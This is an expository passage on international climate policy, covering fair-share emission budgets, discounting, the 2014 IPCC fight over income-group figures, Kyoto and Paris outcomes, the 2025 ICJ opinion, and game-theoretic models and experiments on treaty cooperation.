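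Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Fairness and Growth*, study the rule of equal cumulative emissions per person in more detail. For each year from 1850 to 2022, they multiply a country's share of the world's population by the world's emissions, then subtract what the country emitted. The sum of these differences is the country's credit or debt. To this they add the country's population share of the remaining budget, which they put at 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They discount older emissions by 2% a year, partly because early industrialisers had less efficient technology.

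Most advanced economies have strongly negative budgets, and most poorer countries have positive but limited ones. Hale and colleagues also simulate what would happen if poorer countries caught up with rich ones by 2050 and their emissions rose with income as they have in the past. Many would exceed their fair shares. The remaining countries' unused allowances would cover only 17% of the total shortfall, including rich countries' debts. They would cover 38% if every country's emissions responded to growth as those of advanced economies do.

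With a looser target of 2°C, unused allowances cover 82% of the shortfall, or more than all of it if poorer countries get the cleaner technology. Loosening the target therefore makes the burden easier to share, so governments cannot set the target and divide the work entirely separately.

Countries' shares of historical emissions also depend on what we count. Hale and colleagues leave out emissions from clearing forests and from gases other than carbon dioxide. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, counted all greenhouse gases since 1850 and found that the 23 developed countries with a duty to provide climate finance had produced under 40% of them, and nine emerging economies at least 30%. In a comment on a 2014 IPCC draft, reprinted in *The Politics of Approval*, a government put developed countries' share at 52% for 1850 to 2010. These figures probably differ partly because the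 counts treat different countries as developed. All of them could be correct, and negotiators can choose the one that suits their country.

### What future damage is worth today

Much of the cost of cutting emissions falls now, but much of the benefit will come decades or centuries later. To compare the two, economists discount future amounts, which means converting them to smaller present values. The present value of damage *D* that occurs *t* years from now is *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate.

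At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is equivalent to about $249 billion today, but at 5% it is equivalent to only $7.6 billion. Two governments that accept the same forecast of damage could therefore differ by a factor of more than 30 on how much it is worth spending to prevent it.

Economists often calculate the rate from three numbers:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* measures how much less we care about people's welfare merely because they live later, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used roughly 0.1% for *δ*, 1 for *η* and 1.3% for *g*, which gives 1.4%. William Nordhaus has used 1.5% for *δ* and 2 for *η*. With growth of 1.75%, these values give 5%.

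Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how fast economies will grow. But we cannot learn from climate research how much a person born in 2100 should count. Sunstein argues that future generations will probably be much richer than we are, which makes it less obvious that we should sacrifice for them, and that spending too much now could leave them with less wealth.

Surveys suggest that economists disagree less about the discount rate than Stern and Nordhaus do. In a survey of more than 200 experts that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median recommended rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters found it acceptable. At 2%, the trillion dollars of damage is worth about $138 billion today. However, respondents often reached similar rates by different reasoning, and many did not use the formula above.

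Estimates of the damage itself have varied more. In the early 1990s, Nordhaus asked 19 experts how much 3°C of warming by 2090 would cost, and their best guesses ranged from nothing to 21% of world output. Natural scientists gave far higher figures than mainstream economists. In 2021, the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University surveyed 738 economists who had published on climate change. They typically estimated damage of about $30 trillion a year by 2075 if warming continued on its current path, and 74% agreed that "immediate and drastic action" was necessary. Economists who publish on climate change may be more worried about it than others, but the result suggests that the gradual approach Storm criticised had lost support.

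### How governments cut the income groups from a 2014 summary

Less than seven months after the IPCC approved its 2013 finding on human influence, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the panel's report on mitigation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the meeting in detail.

The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. It showed how much each group emitted and how this had changed. RealClimate (2014) describes one graph in which emissions had risen over the previous ten years in upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, but had stagnated in high-income ones, such as Germany.

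Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and had not settled whether it would keep the old division into developed and developing countries. *The Politics of Approval* reports their written comments on the draft. Developed countries generally asked for more emphasis on present and future emissions. The Chinese government objected that the results for 2000 to 2010 depended heavily on the choice of start and end years, and asked for figures on past emissions per person. These statistics favour different rules for sharing the burden, much as they do for countries A and B.

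A smaller group discussed the income categories over three days. The authors argued that researchers used the categories widely and that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. They also said that using four groups kept similar countries together and different ones apart. Opponents replied that a World Bank classification had no place in a climate report, that income did not "capture history", and that other measures, such as human development, mattered too. Some wanted to use the UNFCCC's own lists, but the authors answered that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

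One statistical objection was that grouping countries by their income at a single date had biased the results. Critics who raised it had a point. If we sort countries by their income at the end of a decade, the upper-middle group will tend to include countries that began the decade poor and grew quickly, so the group's emissions will appear to have risen faster.

But the opponents also rejected compromises that dealt with the political problem. Some governments proposed a footnote stating that the categories were only for presenting data, but others called it insufficient. On the last day of the group's talks, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a note on methods, and to keep four groups much like the original ones. Several countries refused, arguing that policymakers would take material from the summary into the treaty negotiations.

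On Friday evening, Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist and one of the three co-chairs, told the full meeting that the group had failed. He proposed deleting four figures, and the delegates agreed:

- carbon dioxide emissions by region;
- greenhouse gas emissions by income group;
- trends in each income group's emissions;
- emissions by income group, comparing where people burned the fuel with where they consumed the goods.

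Delegates also argued over the accompanying text. Many opposed even the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries", so the group deleted two paragraphs and part of a third. Some governments then wanted to keep references to the relevant chapters of the full report, but China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those that objected, and the references were also deleted. A German proposal to mention that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry also failed.

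Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico joined the United States and the EU in expressing concern about the deletions, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. Developing countries were protecting their negotiating positions, but so was at least one developed country, whose delegate cautioned against mentioning technology transfer because it was contentious in the UNFCCC. The delegates agreed that climate change has the features of a global collective action problem, but they added a footnote explaining that the usual term for this, a "global commons problem", had no particular implications for how to share the effort.

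Governments also cut the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins's *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) reproduces a letter to the co-chairs about the text he had helped draft. A small group began discussing this text at about 11 p.m. on the Friday, with two hours to find acceptable wording, and removed almost 75% of it. Many delegates were also UNFCCC negotiators, so they were being asked to approve an assessment of their own work. Stavins blamed the procedure for this conflict of interest and did not single out any country.

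The full report and its longer Technical Summary kept the deleted material. Twelve developing countries registered reservations about those documents, according to *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014). The twelve included Saudi Arabia and India, but also the Maldives and the Bahamas, which rising seas threaten more than most countries.

### Three readings in *Science*

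People who had helped write the report published three articles about the dispute in *Science* that July. They agreed on what had happened but drew different lessons from it.

David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the categories and published the deleted material. They thought no one could stabilise the climate without both industrialised and emerging economies, so governments needed to see how emissions were shifting between them. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, quotes Victor's complaint that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of work. Victor would have liked a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats but did not expect governments to accept one.

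Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that a choice of categories has political implications even when the data are correct, and they thought it too simple to accuse governments of overreach. In their view, government approval distinguished the IPCC from other producers of technical reports, and scientists and policymakers should talk more and earlier.

Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers, who show the possible routes, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. They regarded the summary as scientifically credible despite the cuts, but thought facts and values were so entangled in assessing policy that reorganising the procedure would not solve the problem. A statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), adds that Edenhofer would have liked more agreement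 on how past climate policies had performed.

Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, reports his argument that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts gave any hint of the coming fight over country data. But there were some warnings, though they may have been few. The comments in *The Politics of Approval* show several governments contesting how the drafts grouped countries, and governments had already argued over the subject when they approved the report's outline. It is less clear whether an earlier discussion would have produced a compromise, since the delegates failed to find one in three days.

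The IPCC's consensus rule alone cannot explain the deletions. A few objections could block text in Berlin, but they could also have blocked the findings on human influence, where countries that disliked the wording eventually gave way. The Berlin figures showed only who was producing emissions, not who should cut them, but that was close enough to a division of the work for several governments to refuse. Proposed measures have met similar resistance. During the sixth assessment, fossil fuel producers succeeded in removing references to the need to phase out fossil fuels, according to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*.

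### Two questions for finding the obstacle

Two questions can help us tell which gap is blocking a treaty:

- Would a treaty follow if everyone accepted the danger tomorrow?
- Would a treaty follow if the remedy became free?

If accepting the danger would be enough but a free remedy would not, the hazard gap is the obstacle. If the reverse is true, the obstacle is the remedy gap. Sometimes either change would be enough, as when governments half believe in a danger and the remedy is moderately expensive. If neither would be enough, both gaps may have to close, or there may be another obstacle, such as a fear that other countries will cheat.

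Both questions need careful wording. To accept the danger, a government must accept both what causes it and how serious it is. A remedy is free only if it costs nobody anything, including those who profit from the harm. Cheap clean energy could save an oil importer a great deal of money and still cost Saudi Arabia most of its export income.

We can apply these questions to the Senate's resolution. The senators already accepted a need for global action, so agreement that the climate was changing would probably not have won their votes for Kyoto. A free remedy would have removed their worry about the economy and given developing countries less reason to refuse commitments of their own. This suggests the remedy gap was the larger obstacle in 1997. The answer is less certain if we suppose the senators had expected a catastrophe within their lifetimes, because they might then have accepted a treaty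 they considered unfair.

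## How far the Kyoto and Paris commitments fell short

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol less than five months after the Senate set its conditions for a climate treaty, and the protocol did not meet them. It set emission limits only for 38 developed and former communist countries, whose combined emissions were to average 5.2% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012.

| Party | Limit compared with 1990 | What happened |
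|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members at the time) | −8% | Complied |
| United States | −7% | Never ratified |
| Japan | −6% | Complied by buying permits |
| Canada | −6% | Announced its withdrawal in 2011 |
| Russia | 0% | Complied with a large surplus |
| Norway | +1% | Complied by buying permits |
| Australia | +8% | Ratified late, in 2007, and complied |
| China, India and other developing countries | None | – |

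These percentages are a poor guide to how much each country had to do, because a limit requires a country to act only if it would otherwise have emitted more. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but its economy had shrunk so much since the fall of the Soviet Union that by 1997 it was emitting about 30% less than that. It could let its emissions rise for years, or sell the unused part of its allowance (which critics call "hot air") to other countries.

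Germany's emissions were at least 10% below the 1990 level by 1997, largely because East German industry had collapsed after reunification. Britain's were about 5% below, partly because power stations had switched from coal to gas. The EU later divided its 8% target among its members, and Germany took on a cut of 21%, a good part of which it had made before the protocol existed.

The protocol measured emissions against 1990 levels, which made it stricter for the United States, where emissions had grown since then, and looser for Russia, where they had collapsed. American negotiators had asked for a 1995 base year but did not get it.

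### Compliance with Kyoto

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, compared the final emissions data with the limits. Of the 36 countries that took part throughout, 27 stayed within their limits. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, together exceeded theirs by only about 1% of the emissions that the protocol capped. They covered the excess with permits or credits, so all 36 complied. As a group, the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than the protocol allowed.

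However, hot air made up 2.2 billion tonnes of this 2.4 billion tonne surplus. The rules for counting carbon absorbed or released by forests and farmland contributed another 0.4 billion. The United States and Canada, had they taken part, would have used up a net 1 billion. Shishlov and colleagues conclude that none of these factors alone would have turned the result into a failure. Subtracting all three, though, turns the surplus into a shortfall of about 1.2 billion tonnes. This estimate is rough, because the United States might have bought some of the hot air.

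Kyoto also had a penalty for a country that exceeded its limit, which had to make up the difference in the next period, with 30% added. But each country was free to refuse a limit for the next period, as Japan, Russia and New Zealand did, so the penalty could be avoided. The amendment that set the second round of limits, for 2013 to 2020, did not enter into force until the last day of 2020.

### Whether Kyoto reduced emissions

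A country can comply with an emissions limit without changing its behavior, so researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without Kyoto to find out whether it made a difference.

In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated Kyoto's effect on emissions, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Governments that already intended to cut emissions were probably readier to accept a limit, so a simple comparison would give Kyoto too much credit. To correct for this, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto. They assumed that joining the court reflects a general liking for treaties and does not itself affect emissions. They estimated that Kyoto had reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7%, but had not reduced their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from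 making the goods they import. More of the emissions in those footprints now came from imports.

Two later studies found about the same figure for domestic emissions. In a sample of 170 countries, Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) matched those with limits to similar ones without. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a synthetic control, a mixture of countries without limits, weighted so that its emissions before the treaty followed the same path as those of the countries with limits. Any later gap between the two paths is an estimate of the treaty's effect.

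Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) also used synthetic controls but applied them to individual countries. They found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced the emissions of the major emitters with binding limits. The results may be less contradictory than they look, since a modest average effect is hard to detect in one country, where a recession or a new gas pipeline can change emissions more than the treaty does. The choice of comparison countries is a weakness in all four studies, because most countries without limits were developing ones, and few of them resemble Germany or Japan.

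The countries with limits produced only about a fifth of the world's emissions, so even if 7% is right, they would have lowered the global total by less than 2%.

### Kyoto's effect on the temperature

The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated around 2000 that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. In their region-by-region model of the economy, energy use and climate, high-income countries kept to fixed limits while emissions grew elsewhere, so the protocol covered a shrinking share of global emissions.

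The famous figure depends as much on the model as on the protocol. Nordhaus and Boyer expected warming of only 2.42°C by 2100 with no climate policy. The policy they considered economically optimal reduced this by 0.08°C, to 2.34°C. Kyoto achieved over a third of that reduction, though at a much higher cost.

Other models produced different estimates. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto* estimates that temperatures would differ from a moderate baseline by less than 0.1°C at any time in the following century. Prinn, Harnisch and colleagues calculated in *Multi Gas Assessment of the Kyoto Protocol* that extending Kyoto to 2100 would reduce the predicted warming by about 17%. If 2.42°C of warming were otherwise expected, the reduction would be about 0.4°C, more than ten times Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate. The protocol set limits only up to 2012, so each team had to make assumptions about what governments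 would do over the following 88 years.

None of these estimates shows that the commitments could have kept warming low without later treaties that were stricter and covered more countries. Kyoto's supporters had always described it as a first step, but governments could not agree on the next step.

### Which duties bind under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is a treaty and does create legal duties. Each party must:

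- prepare and submit an NDC, and submit a new one every five years;
- pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it;
- report its emissions and its progress.

The Paris Agreement does not require a party to meet the target in its nationally determined contribution (NDC). Each new NDC is supposed to be more ambitious than the last, but no one has the power to reject a weak one. A committee looks into failures to comply, and the agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

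Negotiators chose this design largely because of the United States. A binding emissions target would have needed the consent of the Senate, where Kyoto had no prospect of passing. But President Obama could join a treaty without such a target on his own authority. On the last day in Paris, American officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", and the organisers announced the change as a technical correction.

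The design suited developing countries as well. China and India could accept the same procedural duties as everyone else because they would set their own emissions cuts. These shared duties also removed the senators' complaint that the treaty exempted developing countries. Leaving each country's share of the work unsettled made nearly universal membership possible, and by 2025 only Iran, Libya and Yemen had not ratified the agreement.

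Most parties did not meet even their procedural duties on time. They had to submit NDCs for 2035 by February 2025, and 95% missed the deadline, according to Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*. Those that missed it faced no penalty. By that September, 64 parties had submitted or announced an NDC, and by October 2026 about two-thirds of all countries had done so.

### The emissions gap

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on the emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what a temperature goal requires. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the latest edition, which UNEP released on 21 October 2026. World emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The table shows the reductions from that level, with the range across scenarios in brackets.

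| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their new NDCs in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% (0–23%) | 24% (9–51%) |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% (15–36%) | 45% (30–60%) |

UNEP now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.6°C. In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, about as much as carbon dioxide emissions fell in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy. It would also require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is not sure that this can be done.

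The change of scenario cuts the 2035 gap between the pledges and 1.5°C to 16 billion tonnes, from the 25 billion it would have been by the previous year's standard. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, warns that this decrease is not progress. Past delays have put the older, safer scenarios out of reach, so UNEP is measuring the pledges against a worse one.

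UNEP also estimates how much warming policies and pledges would lead to, as does Climate Action Tracker, a research project that evaluates governments' climate plans. The table compares UNEP's last two reports with Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| Assumption | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
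| Countries fulfil their NDCs | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also reach all their net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

A net-zero target is a country's promise that, usually by 2050 or later, it will remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The lower figure for NDCs in the 2025 report applies if poorer countries receive the foreign help that some of their pledges depend on. UNEP gives the levels that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives a middle estimate, so their figures are not quite comparable. Both sets of figures are also uncertain, with Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies running from 2.2 to 3.4°C.

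ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP blames the latest deterioration on the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and on revised figures for past emissions.

Weak pledges seem to be a bigger problem for Paris than the lack of enforcement that critics often complain about. If every country fully carried out its NDC, UNEP's projection of warming would fall only from 2.8 to 2.6°C. The 2025 report found the same pattern in projected emissions for 2030. Countries' policies were on course to miss their unconditional pledges by 5 billion tonnes, while the pledges themselves would leave emissions 12 billion tonnes above a path to 2°C and 20 billion above one to 1.5°C.

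### How much credit Paris deserves

Supporters of the Paris Agreement can point to a large improvement. UNEP calculates that the policies in place in 2015 would have led to warming of just below 4°C, over a degree more than it projects now. In its 2025 report, UNEP calls the agreement "pivotal" in this change. World emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2016, but by 0.8% a year over the past decade.

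Not all of the improvement since 2015 is due to the agreement, because some of it comes from changes in how researchers calculate. Projected warming fell by 0.3°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, but Tandon and Keating report that updated methods accounted for 0.1°C of this. The American withdrawal was about to cancel another 0.1°C. That left about 0.1°C for all the new pledges and policies in the rest of the world, in a year when governments were supposed to raise their ambitions. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports that Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said countries had had three chances to deliver on Paris and had "landed off target" each time.

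Technology accounts for some of the rest. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts expected ten years ago. The agreement may have helped by persuading investors that governments were serious, but solar panels were becoming cheaper long before 2015.

Domestic policies have also worked in some places. In 2024, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and looked for sudden drops in emissions that other causes could not explain. They found 63 cases in which one or more policies had produced a large reduction. Governments can therefore cut emissions when they choose to, but most of the policies had no large effect that the method could detect. The study did not test whether governments adopted the successful policies because of the Paris Agreement.

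The timing is only partial evidence that the treaty worked. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, with advances in some countries cancelling out reversals in others. If regular rounds of pledges steadily raised ambition, projections should have kept falling. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1% in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

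The Paris Agreement probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement before 2021, because it gave governments a common goal and a deadline for announcing their plans. We cannot say how much, because almost every country joined, leaving no group of similar countries outside the agreement for comparison. Researchers had such a group for Kyoto but still disagreed about that treaty's effect.

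### Experiments on pledge and review

Pledge and review has no historical comparison, so some researchers have tested it in the laboratory. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) had groups of people play a game for real money in which everyone lost if the group contributed too little. Players proposed a target for the group, pledged individual amounts and then decided what to pay. In some groups, players also assessed one another in a review. The review led players to choose higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on what they paid.

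Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) compared three things that groups could negotiate over. The players differed in how much they gained from cooperation and how much it cost them. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as in Paris. Others negotiated a set of commitments tailored to each player, as in Kyoto. The rest negotiated a single commitment that applied equally to all, such as a common carbon price. The groups with a single commitment cooperated most, whether or not the rules enforced the agreement. A single commitment makes it easy to offer "I will if you will", because nobody can raise the others' contributions without raising their own.

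But the experiment gave those players the uniform rule as a starting point. Governments would first have to agree to negotiate about such a rule, and the quarrel over past emissions suggests that many would consider it unfair.

Public pressure may work better on governments than on players in a laboratory, because governments have voters. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) told samples of Americans about foreign criticism of their country's record under the Paris Agreement, and found that the criticism increased support for complying. It worked best when the country had done part of what it promised and less well when it had done nothing, so shaming seems to have the least influence on the governments that most need it. A government could also weaken the effect by defending itself. Democrats responded more than Republicans.

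### How credible the pledges are

David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Dannenberg asked more than 800 climate diplomats and scientists which pledges they believed. In results published in 2022, the experts tended to rate the most ambitious pledges, especially Europe's, as the most credible. They thought a pledge's credibility depended heavily on the stability of the country's political institutions.

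This is encouraging, because we might have expected ambitious governments to promise too much. But countries can also keep a promise by making it easy. Rogelj notes that countries on track for their NDCs have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. In its 2025 report, UNEP expected Turkey and Russia to beat their pledges and Britain and Canada to miss theirs, so judging countries only by whether they keep their pledges would put Russia ahead of Britain.

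Long-term promises are harder to believe. In 2023, Rogelj and colleagues assessed national net-zero targets by whether they were legally binding, whether a detailed plan supported them and whether existing policies were already reducing emissions. About 90% of the targets inspired little confidence. Warming by 2100 would be around 1.7°C if every country reached its target, but 2.6°C if countries only continued their current policies. The projection of about 2°C in the last row above also depends on promises that fall due after today's leaders have left office.

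### The 2025 opinion of the International Court of Justice

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas and cyclones, led a campaign to get a court's opinion on questions that governments could not agree on. In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, what states must do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail to do it. The ICJ answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

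It gave states less freedom than the text of the Paris Agreement seems to leave them. According to the judges:

- a party may not put whatever it likes in its NDC, which has to reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal;
- a party must make a serious effort to achieve its NDC, even though missing the number is not automatically a breach;
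- the main goal is now 1.5°C;
- states also have a duty under customary law, which applies without a treaty, to prevent significant harm to the climate.

The last point means a country does not escape its obligations by leaving the climate treaties. A country that breaches those obligations may have to stop the conduct and, if a victim can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage, pay compensation. The judges mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as possible breaches.

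The ICJ's opinion goes further towards settling who must act than anything governments had negotiated, but it contains no formula for how much each country must do. The effort the law requires of a country depends on its historical emissions, level of development and circumstances. Governments have argued about these considerations since 1992, and the court did not say how much weight each one has.

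The opinion is also advisory. To get a binding judgment, one state would have to sue another, and the ICJ can hear such a case only if both accept its jurisdiction. The two largest emitters, China and the United States, have not given the general acceptance that would make such a suit easier.

The ICJ's opinion has so far had mostly indirect influence. UNEP cited it in 2025 as a reason for governments to keep pursuing the 1.5°C goal even after warming passes that level. Vanuatu has pressed the UN General Assembly to put the opinion into practice, despite American opposition. National courts can enforce climate duties more directly. In January 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, its Caribbean island territory, and ordered it to adopt stricter emission targets. That ruling rested mainly on the European Convention on Human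 Rights, so the Dutch government might have lost even without the ICJ's opinion.

The judges delivered the opinion while most governments were still preparing their NDCs for 2035, which gave them an early opportunity to respond. Climate Action Tracker considers that round of pledges closed, and it projects 2.6°C of warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as the year before.

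## Why agreement on the danger does not produce agreement on the remedy

Most governments accept the IPCC's findings, yet their pledges would still lead to about 2.6°C of warming. If scientific consensus is not enough to produce ambitious policy, as Grundmann argued, something else must be holding governments back. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- Free riding: a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes any itself.
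- Uncertain thresholds: nobody knows how much warming would set off a catastrophe, so no government can tell whether its own cuts would prevent one.
- Domestic losers: climate policy harms industries and regions that are powerful enough to block it.
- Dislike of the remedy: people who object to the usual solutions become less willing to believe in the danger.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different responses. For example, better knowledge of the climate might reduce the uncertainty about thresholds, but it would do little for a coal miner who expects to lose a job.

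### A treaty among ten countries

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) worked out what free riding implies for treaties. He assumed that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. An example with ten imaginary countries shows how this limits what a treaty can achieve.

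In a model with ten identical countries, each chooses whether to cut its emissions. One country's cut gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, for a total of 10, but costs the country that makes it 4.5. No country will cut alone, because it would lose 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. If all ten cut, each would gain 10 − 4.5 = 5.5.

Suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. With four members, each cut costs 4.5 and brings the members a total of 4, so none of them cuts. With five, each cut brings them 5, so they all cut. Each member gains 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, and each of the five outsiders gains 5 without cutting.

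This arrangement is stable:

- If a member left, the other four would stop cutting, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5.
- If an outsider joined, it would get 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 instead of 5.

The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

| Cost of a cut | Countries that cut | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | – | 5 | 5 |
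| 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 10, without a treaty | 9.5 | – | 95 | 95 |

Fewer countries cut when the cost falls from 4.5 to 1.5 because a member stays only if its departure would make the others stop cutting. At a cost of 1.5, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so any member of a three-country treaty could leave and still benefit from the other two's cuts. In general, the stable treaty has the smallest number of members for which cutting is worthwhile.

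When the cost is 9.5, all ten countries join, but the treaty leaves them little better off. When the cost is 1.5, a treaty of all ten would be very valuable, but the stable treaty achieves only a fifth of what is possible. Once the cost falls below 1, each country gains from its own cut, so all of them act without a treaty.

In Barrett's second model, countries play the game repeatedly and can threaten to suspend their own cuts whenever another country cheats. But a country that stops cutting also harms itself, so after someone cheats, the others will be tempted to forgive and start again. If everyone expects this, the threat is weak. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

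### The ratio of cost to benefit

The outcome in this model depends on the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to the country that makes it. A cheaper substitute lowers this ratio by reducing the cost, and evidence that the danger is worse than expected lowers it by raising the benefit. The hazard gap and the remedy gap are therefore not independent. If a cut costs 1.5 and new research raises its estimated benefit to each country from 1 to 2, every country will act without a treaty, just as it would if the cost had halved.

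But a partial improvement can shrink the treaty. If the cost is 4.5 and the benefit rises from 1 to 2, the stable treaty goes from five countries to three. This result depends on governments calculating exactly when the others would give up, so we should not take it as a forecast that better science will reduce cooperation. It does show that lowering the ratio of cost to benefit may not help much until the ratio falls below 1.

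The ratio includes only the benefit to the country itself. Evidence that climate change will devastate Bangladesh does not lower the ratio for Canada, unless Canadians care about people in Bangladesh or expect the devastation there to harm them too. Governments can therefore agree on the total damage and still have very different incentives.

### Where the free-riding model fits

The Paris Agreement is roughly what we would expect, since nearly every country has joined a treaty that requires little of its members. The Montreal Protocol is harder to explain because, as Osmani and Tol point out, the basic free-riding model cannot account for treaties with such high membership.

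Countries may have agreed to cut CFCs because the cuts were cheap. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, notes that Barrett's 1994 theory implies the Montreal Protocol cannot have gone far beyond what countries would have done on their own. Dugoua disputes that reading and argues that a treaty can itself lower costs by pushing companies to innovate.

The ozone treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which can make joining worthwhile. If making the cut costs 4.5, a country that joins the treaty of five gains 1 from its own cut, so joining makes it 3.5 worse off. If staying out cost it more than 3.5 in lost trade, it would join, and so would all the others. A treaty can therefore overcome free riding, but only if its members are willing to penalise outsiders, and the climate treaties contain no such penalty.

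### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Barrett (1999) treats climate change and many other shared problems as versions of the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. A catastrophe that begins at a known threshold could change these incentives. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when avoiding the threshold is valuable enough, countries will keep an agreement without outside enforcement, because a country that failed to do its part would bring the catastrophe on itself as well as on everyone else.

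In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips, ten worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group, and each contributed chip paid 5 cents to every member. If the group contributed too few, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

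When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, each could contribute a fair share by giving all the cheap chips and five of the expensive ones. Anyone who kept those five would save €5 but lose €15. The best choice was to contribute if the others did, so the players only had to coordinate.

In other groups the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each additional chip within that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who gave it. With the usual 5 cents per chip, the player gained 20 cents, far less than the €1 that an expensive chip cost. The whole group gained €2. The group would have done best by contributing everything, but each player did better by keeping the expensive chips, so the players again faced a prisoners' dilemma.

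The students' behavior largely fit this reasoning. At least eight in ten groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, and hardly any had a real chance of avoiding it when they did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Players who did not know the threshold still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than they proposed and contributed even less.

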